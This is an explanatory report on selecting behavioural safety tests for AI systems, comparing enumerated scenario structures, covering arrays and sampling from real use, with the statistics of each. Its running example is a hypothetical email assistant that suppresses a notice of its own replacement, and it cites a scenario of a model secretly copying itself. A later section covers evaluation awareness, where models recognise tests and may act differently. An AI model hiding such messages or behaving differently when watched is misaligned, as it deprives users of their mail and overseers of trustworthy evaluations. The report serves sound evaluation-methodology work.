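# Enumerating scenario structures or sampling realistic tasks: how to cover an AI system's behaviour in safety tests

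## What safety tests try to cover, and two ways of choosing them

Companies that build AI systems test them for safety before release, mostly by watching their behaviour. In a behavioural safety evaluation, a tester puts the system in a situation, records what it does and judges whether the action was safe. These tests treat the system as a black box because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, researchers do not yet understand the internal workings of these systems well enough to judge safety from them. The tests discussed here measure what a system tends to do rather than what it is able to do.

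No tester can stage every situation that a widely used system will encounter. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, describe how the number of test cases multiplies with each new condition that testers vary. Testers therefore have to choose which situations to test, and there are two broad ways to do it. In structural enumeration, they list the conditions that make up a situation and work through their combinations according to a rule. In naturalistic sampling, they draw situations from real use, or a close imitation of it, in the proportions in which they occur.

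### An email assistant, described twice

Suppose an AI assistant reads a worker's incoming email, sorts it and writes a summary each morning. It might act unsafely by suppressing a message, whether by deleting it, archiving it or leaving it out of the summary, so that the user never learns of it. Email is a common setting for tests of AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) includes four environments from the benchmark AgentSafetyBench: email, health, travel and social media.

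A tester who enumerates starts with a scenario structure, which describes the situation as a set of factors, each with one chosen setting. A factor is a condition that can vary, and a setting is one of the forms it can take. For the email assistant, the factors and settings might look like this:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Content of the message | routine business; a complaint about the assistant; notice that another product will replace the assistant |
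| Human oversight | present (the user approves every action); absent |
| User's availability | at work; away all week |
| Standing instruction | none; keep the inbox short; pass on everything from colleagues |
| Power over mail | label only; label and archive; label, archive and delete |

The settings give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. Of these, 27 make no sense, because a user who is away all week cannot approve every action. For each of the remaining 81, the tester writes a mailbox, an instruction and a message, and runs the assistant.

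A tester who samples draws at random from a log of real mail that the assistant has handled, and so doesn't have to decide in advance which conditions matter. The draws follow the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs when a system is in real use. Three thousand draws would be mostly invoices, meeting changes and newsletters. The term comes from software engineering. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) explains that he and his colleagues developed the idea in the 1980s to make tests as realistic as possible and to have reliability figures reflect that realism.

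The two kinds of material also look different to the system under test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare a typical written scenario with the raw input that an agent would receive at work. In the written scenario, the model reads a short paragraph saying that a retrained version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it will. In the raw input, news of the replacement appears in a cheerful email about a software update, between chat messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody asks the agent anything. A tester who enumerates scenarios could write either kind, but one with 81 mailboxes to fill will be tempted to keep them short.

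### Whether it fails, and how often

Suppose the assistant's only defect is that it suppresses a replacement notice whenever the user is away. Nine of the 81 scenarios combine a replacement notice with an absent user. A tester who runs all 81 sees nine failures and can identify the conditions that produce them. This settles whether some condition makes the assistant fail.

Nine out of 81 is 11%, but that figure doesn't measure how often users will lose mail, because the list gives every combination the same weight. The relevant measure is the failure rate, the probability that one input drawn from a stated distribution leads to unsafe behaviour. If a replacement notice reaches an absent user once in every 50,000 messages, the failure rate in use is 1 in 50,000. The tester with 3,000 random messages then has a 94% chance of seeing no failure. The nine failures still matter, because on a service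 that handles a million messages a day the defect would hide about twenty of them daily.

Enumerated scenarios can miss a fault that random sampling would find. Suppose the assistant also drops the last message of any long thread. Thread length was never a factor, so if all 81 scenarios use a single short email, none will reveal this fault. If long threads cause a loss once in 200 messages, 3,000 random draws will include about fifteen cases.

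OpenAI reports on the two questions separately. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its language models, has one section on "challenging" prompts and another on "representative" ones. OpenAI built the challenging set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". To estimate error rates in actual use, the company replays real conversations using the new model.

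A calculation in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the two answers can be. It uses published refusal rates from a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts that researchers use to compare models. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, refused 65% of the prompts about sexual content and 68% of those about violence and extremism. In WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots, sexual content made up 5.9% of use, and violence and extremism made up 0.8%. Multiplying each category's share of use by the share of its prompts that the model did not refuse gives about 2.1% and 0.25%, an eightfold difference. The estimate is rough, because WildChat's users are not a fair sample of all users and because it assumes that real requests get past the model as often as the benchmark's prompts do, which nobody has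 shown. But it is good enough to show that similar benchmark scores can hide very unequal exposure.

### Coverage of what?

Testers often summarise a suite by its coverage. ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers, defines coverage as the degree to which a suite has exercised "specified coverage items", expressed as a percentage. The percentage therefore depends on which items are specified. TMAP's *Coverage type*, an entry in a handbook of testing method, separates which possibilities the tester distinguishes from how many of those the suite tests, and a percentage measures only the latter.

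Three runs of the email assistant are enough to show why the first matters. Choose them so that each setting in the table appears at least once:

- a routine message, with the user at work and approving every action, no standing instruction, and power only to label;
- a complaint, with the user away, no oversight, an instruction to keep the inbox short, and power to archive;
- a replacement notice, with the user at work, no oversight, an instruction to pass on colleagues' mail, and power to delete.

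These runs cover 100% of the settings, 45% of the possible pairs of settings (30 of 66), and under 4% of the full combinations (3 of 81). A tester could truthfully report any of these percentages. The runs also miss the first defect, because none of them combines the notice with an absent user. The 45% figure is the runs' 2-way coverage. In general, *t*-way coverage is the share of all combinations of settings of any *t* factors that appear in at least one test. A covering array is a small set of tests that brings this share to 100%.

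Testing all 81 combinations would cover that table completely but would leave out everything else, including long threads and messages in Portuguese. Coverage is always measured against a particular set, so a coverage figure is meaningless unless the set is stated.

### What a clean run supports

Even if 3,000 random messages produce no failures, the true failure rate could be above zero. If the failure rate is *p* and the draws are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 messages, that is about 0.1%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

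This is the rule of three: after *n* independent draws with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Doctors have used it for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting keyhole operations without a single death or complication. For the email assistant, 3,000 draws with no failure give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000. That is fifty times the rate of the defect in the example, so the result does not rule the defect out.

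*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety suites. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on none of them has a failure rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on prompts of that kind. A model whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520.

The bound assumes some conditions that real test suites often violate, including independence between prompts. Benchmark authors tend to write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others from the same template. Kaur gives the standard correction. With ten prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, the effective number of prompts falls by a factor of 1.9. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 274, and the bound would roughly double.

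Another is a fixed meaning of "failure", which depends on the grader. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether a response was unsafe. OpenAI, for instance, used language models to check GPT-5's replies against company policy. If the email assistant leaves a message out of the summary but keeps it in the inbox, a strict grader will count that as suppression and a lenient one will not, so changing the grader can change the failure rate even if the assistant stays the same.

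The same input can also give different results on different runs, because language models choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched the majority verdict of twenty runs on the same prompt only 92.5% of the time. This is a problem for enumeration as much as for sampling, because a tester who runs each of the 81 combinations once may record a pass for some that fail one time in five.

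The most important condition is that the bound holds only for the distribution the tester drew from. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all the failures lie in a region that the test almost never reaches but users reach all the time. A test that finds no failures then places no limit on failures in use. If a tester draws three thousand tasks from an accounting firm's mail in March and finds no failures, the result bounds the failure rate only on that firm's mail in March. Extending the bound to other mail requires an argument that the other mail is similar. Passing all 81 scenarios does not support a bound of 3/81 on any failure rate users will experience, because the tester picked the scenarios instead of drawing them from a distribution.

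Kaur also measured how much the common suites differ from real use. On a word-based similarity score, prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against about 9,000 real chatbot queries. Those queries were ordinary traffic, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the suites resemble what real attackers type.

### When the system can tell

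Safety testing relies on the assistant behaving the same way in tests as in real use. It may not do so if it recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions designed to make them tell the two apart. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. This shows that models can recognise a test when asked, but Li and colleagues did not try to measure how often models think of it unprompted.

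The evidence is less clear on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. What a model says may be a poor guide to whether knowledge of testing affects it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports other researchers' finding that knowledge about evaluations, picked up in training, may make a model act more safely even when it never mentions a test.

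The email assistant may identify a tidy mailbox with one ominous message as a test, and may forward the message for that reason. Mail from a real log contains fewer clues that it is a test, so sampling has some advantage here, though a replay can contain clues of its own.

### What existing benchmarks do

Yu and colleagues' calculation about refusals comes from their review of 210 AI safety benchmarks, the broadest available survey of current practice. They searched the main machine learning, language processing and AI ethics venues, along with preprints, for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They filtered the results by hand and coded the benchmarks in batches. After 160 benchmarks, they found no new patterns in further batches of 10 to 15, but continued to 210 to make sure. A second author cross-checked each coding.

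Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for risks that their makers named in advance, using triggers that were also fixed in advance, such as a set list of known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Another 33 search for new forms of a familiar risk, and just two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, and 143 (68%) use isolated single-turn exchanges, which would leave out most of what an email assistant does. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as indicative. That is sensible, because stopping when no new themes appear works well for finding the range of practices but less well for estimating how common each one is.

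Naming a risk in advance involves much less than writing down a scenario structure, so the 81% doesn't measure how common enumeration is. A benchmark can be presented as a test for deception but consist of several hundred prompts that its designers happened to think of. Such a list has no stated set of combinations, so its coverage can't be expressed as a percentage. It also isn't based on an operational profile, so its pass rate doesn't describe any population.

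## Covering arrays: testing every small combination of conditions

The email assistant has only 81 workable scenarios, so testers can run them all, but most systems have far more. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. Testers can run only a tiny fraction of those, so they need a reason to expect that fraction to reveal the faults. One possible reason is that most software failures depend on only a few conditions at once.

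### How many conditions a failure needs

In 1999, researchers at NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute, began reading records of software failures and counting the conditions that had to coincide to trigger each one. Slides published by NASA describe a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. That failure required two conditions, because neither causes it alone.

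Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from the development of a large scientific database at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They compared the results with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) added network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

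| System | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six conditions. In a separate set of 3,045 flaws that let attackers knock a service offline, 93% needed only one condition and none needed more than three. SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, later added data on MySQL and other programs and still reported no failure that needed more than six conditions.

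Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count conditions. Some browser and server reports didn't make clear which conditions were necessary, and the researchers counted the doubtful ones, so some failures towards the right of the table may have needed fewer conditions than it shows. Someone planted the collision-avoidance faults deliberately, so that row partly reflects their choices. The records are also biased in the other direction, because a failure that needs ten conditions to coincide will seldom happen, and people can only report failures that happen. The ceiling of six therefore applies only to the failures people have found, and the code may contain others that need more conditions.

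Still, there is a plausible reason why a few conditions could be enough to trigger a fault. Programs make decisions at branches, such as "if the altitude is 0", and most branches depend on very few variables. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei tabulated 7,685 branch conditions from aircraft software: 74% involved one variable, 94% at most two and 99% at most four. A test needs only a few particular settings to reach a fault behind such a branch. The triggers in most of the failure records are somewhat more complex, perhaps because testing and use remove the easily triggered faults first.

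If no failure in a system needs more than *t* conditions, a test suite that contains every combination of *t* settings will include a trigger for every failure. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but adds that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. Testing all pairs would have been enough for 97% of the medical device failures but only 62% of the network security failures.

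### Ten factors in six tests

A suite of this kind is a covering array. It can be surprisingly small, because a single test contains many combinations. One test of ten yes/no factors fixes the settings of 45 pairs of factors at once. Ten such factors have 1,024 full combinations and 180 pairs of settings (45 pairs of factors, with four possibilities each). These six tests include all 180:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
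|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

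Test 1 sets every factor to "no". In tests 2 to 6, each factor is "yes" exactly three times, and no two factors are "yes" in the same three tests. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so each way corresponds to one of the ten factors.

To see that every pair of settings appears, take any two factors:

- Both are "no" in test 1.
- Both are "yes" somewhere, because each is "yes" in three of the same five tests, and two sets of three cannot fit into five without overlapping.
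- The first is "yes" while the second is "no" somewhere, because their sets of three are the same size but not identical, so each contains a test that the other lacks. The same argument gives the reverse case.

If a program always gives the same result for the same input and passes all six tests, no pair of these settings is enough on its own to make it fail. Six tests are enough to establish this, but, like a clean run of the 81 scenarios, they don't bound the failure rate in use. They can also miss faults that need three settings, because they contain only 660 of the 960 possible triples (69%). Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give an array of 13 tests that contains all 960.

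### Size and constraints

An array needs at least as many tests as there are combinations of settings for the *t* factors with the most settings, because each test can contain only one of those combinations. Grömping (2024), in *Implementing arrays for fault detection in R software*, gives an example with six factors that have 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 settings. There are 3,360 full combinations, but 56 tests cover every pair. This is the minimum, since the two largest factors have 7 × 8 = 56 combinations.

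Adding factors requires few extra tests. Grömping reports that the same 56 tests have room for about 600 two-setting factors. The yes/no construction above can cover every pair for 210 factors in eleven tests. One test sets every factor to "no", and each factor is "yes" in a different set of six of the other ten.

Raising *t* requires many more tests. For *n* factors with *v* settings each, the size of an array grows roughly as *v*ᵗ log *n*, so raising *t* by one multiplies the number of tests by about *v*. With six settings per factor, *v*ᵗ is 36 for pairs and 46,656 for combinations of six. For the device with 20 inputs and ten values each, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cite a tool that covers all pairs in 180 tests, and they estimate that covering all combinations of four would take about 20,000.

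Real systems also have constraints, which rule out combinations such as the email assistant's user approving every action while away. If an array includes a test with that combination, the tester can't just delete the test, because its nine other pairs are legitimate and may appear nowhere else. Programs that generate arrays therefore take the constraints as input and cover the legitimate pairs without using any impossible combination.

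For the email assistant, nine tests cover all 66 permissible pairs: three with the user at work and approving actions, three with the user at work and no oversight, and three with the user away. Any suite that covers those pairs must include at least one test with a replacement notice sent to an absent user, so it would expose the assistant's habit of suppressing such notices. If the assistant suppressed them only when it could also delete mail, the nine tests could miss the habit, because three settings would have to coincide.

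### Measuring a suite that nobody built as an array

To measure the share of possible combinations that a test suite contains, a tester needs only a table with one row per test and one column per factor. This works for any suite, however the tests were chosen.

NIST developed its measurement tool for a set of spacecraft tests. As Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, engineers had written 7,489 tests for normal operation, faults and performance, relying on their own judgment. The system had 82 variables, of which 75 had two settings, two had four, two had six and three had only one. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) gives the results:

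| Size of combination | Share covered by the spacecraft suite |
|---|---|
| 2 | 94.0% |
| 3 | 83.1% |
| 4 | 66.8% |
| 5 | 53.6% |

This is good coverage for a suite that nobody designed to cover combinations. But its thousands of tests missed 6% of pairs, while a purpose-built array needs at least 36 tests, and probably not many more, to cover them all. Other suites covered a smaller share of pairs. One for train control covered 83% of pairs but only 10% of combinations of six, and six suites for data analytics software at Adobe covered between 12% and 65% of pairs.

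The method also works on naturalistic samples. Some teams record real transactions and replay them after each change to the code. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, report that measuring the coverage of such recordings helped teams improve them. A tester can start from real use and add the rare combinations that the recording missed.

A suite with higher coverage doesn't always find more faults. A simple alternative to an array is to start from an ordinary case and change one factor at a time. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (2013), prove that with yes/no factors this covers 75% of pairs, however many factors there are. They also cite an experiment on five programs with 128 planted faults, in which the one-at-a-time suites found as many faults as suites that covered every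 pair.

### Combinations that occur in use but not in tests

Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker also compare two datasets by their coverage difference, the set of *t*-way combinations that appear in one but not the other. Suppose someone labels a month of the email assistant's real mail with the five factors from the table, lists every pair of settings that occurs, and crosses off the pairs that the tests contain. If "complaint about the assistant, user away" is left over, that situation occurs in real use but nobody has tested it. The number of combinations that the datasets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, measures how similar they are.

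The same comparison can help show whether a model will work somewhere new. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker describe work by Lanus and colleagues, who compare a model's training data with data from a new environment and expect better accuracy when the two differ less. But the comparison won't reveal a combination that is missing from both datasets. For example, a driving simulation might include snow under cloud and dry roads under sun but never snow under sun, and the recorded driving might lack that combination too.

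Testers first used this subtraction to find the causes of failures. They list the combinations in the failing tests and remove any that also appear in a passing test. In Grömping's array of 56, if only test 10 fails, one pair remains as a possible cause. If only test 36 fails, three pairs remain, and the tester needs more experiments to choose between them.

### Repeats and settings in language models

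This elimination works only if a combination that passes once will always pass, which may not be true of language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did not always give the same answer to the same question in the same format. They suggest that each combination may need to appear several times in an array.

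If a combination causes a failure one time in five, it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Running the email assistant's nine tests 14 times each takes 126 runs, more than running all 81 scenarios once. Those 81 runs include the replacement notice and the absent user together nine times, so they would have an 87% chance of revealing such a failure if it depends on that pair alone. For a table this small, the array saves little or nothing. For the device with 20 inputs, running the 180 tests 14 times each would still take only 2,520 runs.

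Settings are harder to list. A browser is Firefox or Internet Explorer, but there is no fixed set of ways to complain about an assistant. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo face a milder version of this problem with continuous quantities such as flow rates. They suggest dividing the range into classes and assuming that a program which handles one value in a class correctly will handle the others too. That assumption is often reasonable for a flow rate but much harder to defend for a complaint, which can be polite, sarcastic or buried several paragraphs into a message.

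Some researchers have avoided this problem by choosing factors that already have lists of settings. Garn, Kampel and Leithner (2023) treated each word in a question as a factor and its synonyms as the settings. They ran the resulting pairwise suites on two early models, T5 and LLaMA, and concluded that the method is workable. When testers describe requests by broader features, the list soon becomes too long to test in full. *STELLAR* (2026) presents a framework that searches for failures in language-model applications, because full coverage of its features is infeasible. The paper compares this framework with a rival method based on 4-way combinations.

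Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues varied the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. Four options have 24 possible orders. The team used six, chosen so that any three options appear in every possible order relative to one another. They counted a question as a failure if the model's choice changed in any of the six. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 88% of the marketing questions correctly in their original order, but changed its answer to 21% of them when the order changed. On four subjects, the team also tested all 23 reorderings of the original. Testing the six orders found 78% to 100% of the failures that the full set found.

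The team didn't compare the array with six orders chosen at random, so the result doesn't show that the array helped. The 100% came from algebra, where the model got only 21% of questions right and changed its answer on 98 of 100, so almost any six orders would have done as well there. Some of the changes may also have come from the run-to-run variation that the team noticed, which is more likely to appear across 23 reorderings than across six.

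### Do a few conditions explain failures in neural networks?

NIST's failure records come from conventional software, and the explanation based on branches doesn't apply to neural networks. A neural network doesn't reach its answer through a series of written conditions on one or two variables, so there is no obvious reason why a few settings would be enough to trigger its failures.

Some evidence suggests that results from small combinations can predict performance under larger ones. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) measured how often image and text classifiers stayed correct after one or two changes to the input, such as blur and brightness. They then trained a second model on those results to predict how often the classifiers would stay correct under three or four changes together. Across four image tasks and one language task, the aggregate error was below 7%, with 60–80%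 fewer runs of the classifier. The predictions are useful for estimating average performance, but an error of several percentage points would hide a failure that occurs once in a thousand inputs.

Some factors may have hardly any systematic effects for a covering array to find. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that changes in prompt format, such as replacing spaces with tabs, had only minor effects on language models, and that different kinds of change acted like interchangeable sources of noise. If so, a covering array of formatting factors may reveal little more than the same number of random variations.

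In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) compared covering arrays with other ways of choosing tests. They tested four models on 1,500 questions about pictures, altering both the picture and the wording. They used five kinds of change for each, at four strengths, which gives 400 combinations per question. Because they ran all 400, they could check what any smaller suite would have missed.

Two of the models were versions of Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models. Of the questions they answered correctly both in the original form and under each change alone, they got 26–29% wrong under at least one combination of changes. In one case, slight blur and slight misspelling were each harmless, but together they changed the answer from "black" to "brown". The models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions, so an average score would hide the failures. Chance doesn't explain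 them, since about 90% recurred when Wan and Wang ran the tests again.

They then allowed 25 joint tests per question, the fewest that can cover every pair of settings here, and counted how many of the vulnerable questions each method found:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs (average of 64) | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
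| Strongest changes first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other models' failures | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The arrays beat random choice on every model, but they missed more than two-fifths of the vulnerable questions. Wan and Wang explain that failures depend on particular settings of all four factors (the kind and strength of each change), whereas the arrays cover only pairs. Testing the strongest changes first beat even the best of the 64 arrays. The most successful method used data on where other models had failed, and collecting that data from scratch would take more than 300,000 model calls.

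These were small models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and "failure" meant a wrong or badly formatted answer. A later section describes the UK AI Security Institute's twelve-factor experiment, which applies designed combinations to questions closer to safety.

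## Random tests against divided test spaces in software, 1984 to 1998

Wan and Wang compared covering arrays with random choice by running both on the same models. Software researchers have studied a more general version of that comparison since the 1980s, mainly through mathematics and simulation. They asked whether testers should draw inputs at random from everything a program accepts or divide the inputs into classes and test every class, which they called partition testing. The email assistant's 81 workable scenarios form one such division, since each stands for all the mailboxes that share its settings.

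Chen, Tse and Yu's *Proportional sampling strategy* (2001) traces the dispute to two textbooks. In 1978, Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing for a program's final tests. A year later, Myers described it as probably the poorest way to choose tests.

### Two ways to spend a hundred tests

For a program with failure rate θ, the chance that *n* independent random tests find at least one failure is

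1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

In partition testing, class *i* has its own failure rate θᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, which the tester draws at random from within the class. With *k* classes, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

For a fair comparison, the numbers n₁ to nₖ add up to *n*.

In this example, a program fails on 0.1% of inputs, and a tester can run 100 tests. The inputs are divided into two classes, one with 1% of the inputs and the other with 99%. The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure.

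| Where the failures lie | Failure rate there | 100 random tests | 50 tests in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the small class | 10% | 9.5% | 99.5% |
| Evenly across both | 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| All in the large class | 0.101% | 9.5% | 4.9% |

Random tests do equally well wherever the failures lie. The even split puts 50 tests in the small class, where random drawing puts about one, so it is almost certain to find failures there. If the small class has no failures, those 50 tests find nothing.

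### Why dividing the inputs helped so little

Duran and Ntafos ran the best-known early comparison of random and partition testing in 1984, a simulation that Hamlet and Taylor describe in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). In one version, a program's inputs fell into 25 classes of random size. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on more than 98% of its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 4.9%. In this version, 32 random tests did as well as one test in each of the 25 classes, even though the setup should have suited partition testing, because a single test nearly always exposes a class that fails on almost everything. Random testing also avoids the work of defining classes, so Duran and Ntafos suggested that it might often find failures with less effort.

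Hamlet and Taylor doubted this and varied the simulation by changing how many classes were bad, how bad they were and how many tests each class received. Partition testing usually did better, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective.

Hamlet and Taylor then questioned the simulation because its programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than released software should, and because it assumed no link between a class's size and its failure rate. When they made random tests less likely to fall in failure-prone classes, the effectiveness of random testing relative to partition testing fell as low as 77%. Whether all the inputs in a class behaved alike mattered less. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by putting extra tests where failures can occur.

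Dividing the inputs more finely helps much less than knowing where failures are likely. Suppose 0.1% of all inputs fail, the classes are equally large, only one contains failures, and each gets one test. Ten classes give a 1% chance of finding a failure, almost the same as ten random tests. With 1,000 classes, every input in the bad class fails, so partition testing is certain to find a failure, while 1,000 random tests have a 63% chance. Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommended "suspicion testing", which puts extra tests on code that an inexperienced programmer wrote, that changed late in the project or that makes someone on the team uneasy.

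Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, replaced the simulations with a formal analysis. As Chen, Tse and Yu summarise it, partition testing does well when some class has a high concentration of failures. It can do many times worse than random testing when failures are spread thinly across the classes and some classes get few tests. Most of Weyuker and Jeng's conditions for success depend on failure rates that nobody knows before testing. But if the classes are equally large and receive equal numbers of tests, partition testing is never worse than random testing at finding at least one failure, whatever the failure rates.

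### Tests in proportion to class size

Real classes are rarely the same size, but Chen and Yu proved in 1994 that unequal sizes don't matter if each class receives tests in proportion to its size. In the two-class example, the small class then gets one test and the large class gets 99. The chance of finding a failure is 10.0% if all the failures lie in the small class and 9.5% in the other two cases.

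If class *i* holds a share pᵢ of the inputs, proportional testing gives it *n*pᵢ of the *n* tests. The chance that every test passes is then the *n*th power of the geometric mean of the classes' pass rates, weighted by pᵢ. For random tests, it is the *n*th power of the arithmetic mean with the same weights, 1 − θ. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so proportional tests are never more likely than random ones to miss every failure.

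Chen and Yu later proved that no other allocation guarantees this for every program. Any other allocation gives some class less than its share of tests, and all the failures may lie in that class, as in the last row of the table.

Proportional allocation guarantees only a modest benefit, though. When all the failures are in the small class, it raises the chance of finding one by half a percentage point, while an even split raises it by 90 points. Chen and colleagues recommend proportional allocation to testers who know nothing about where failures lie, and accept that others may do better by using what they know. In an experiment with faults planted in published programs, a version of proportional allocation with equal-sized classes and one test in each beat random testing by about 7.5% on average.

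Ntafos objected that exact proportions can require an enormous number of tests. If a replacement notice reaches an absent user of the email assistant once in 50,000 messages, proportional allocation gives that situation one test in every 50,000. Chen and colleagues replied that testers can approximate the proportions, though this loses the strict guarantee. Their procedure gives every class one test, then assigns each further test to the class with the lowest ratio of tests to inputs.

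How a tester divides the tests also affects what they can conclude if no test fails. Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, disputed some earlier conclusions that partition testing is inefficient. Part of their analysis, which Chen and colleagues use, treats a divided suite as if it were a random test of a program with a different failure rate. If the suite is proportional, that rate is at least as high as the real one, so any upper bound on it also applies to the real rate.

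If 100 random or proportional tests in the two-class example produce no failures, the overall failure rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. If the tests are split evenly between the classes, that upper limit rises to about 5.8%, because only 50 tests reach the class that holds 99% of the inputs. Weighting the results by real frequencies, which a later section explains, doesn't make up for having fewer tests in that class.

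### Musa's operational profiles

Chen and colleagues measure a class by the number of possible inputs in it, but users choose some inputs more often than others. The proof also holds if a class's size means its share of actual use, which is the measure Musa's operational profiles use to allocate tests.

In *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, Musa (1999) illustrates the method with Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service he adapted from an AT&T project. Subscribers enter the numbers where they expect to be, and the service forwards their voice and fax calls. The profile lists eleven operations with their probabilities. Fax calls account for 15% of use, entering phone numbers for 10%, adding a subscriber for 0.05%, and recovery from a hardware failure for one operation in a million. So the team gave fax calls 15% of the test cases.

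Before testing, the team sets a target for failures per unit of use. It then runs the tests, repairs what fails and tracks the ratio of the estimated failure rate to the target. For Fone Follower, this ratio began near 16. In theory the team can consider release when the ratio falls to 1, but Musa waits for 0.5 to allow for statistical error. He also requires the team to repair any outstanding severe failures.

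If tests were allocated only by how often each operation is used, hardware recovery would get none in any suite of practical size, even though a failure there could cut off every subscriber. Musa therefore also considers how critical each operation is. This is sensible, but the results no longer reflect normal use unless the team corrects for the extra tests.

In *A software reliability engineering success story*, Jensen (1995) reports that customer satisfaction rose and costs fell after AT&T adopted this kind of testing for its Definity office telephone system. AT&T introduced other changes over the same period, including incremental development, so the improvement may not have come from the tests.

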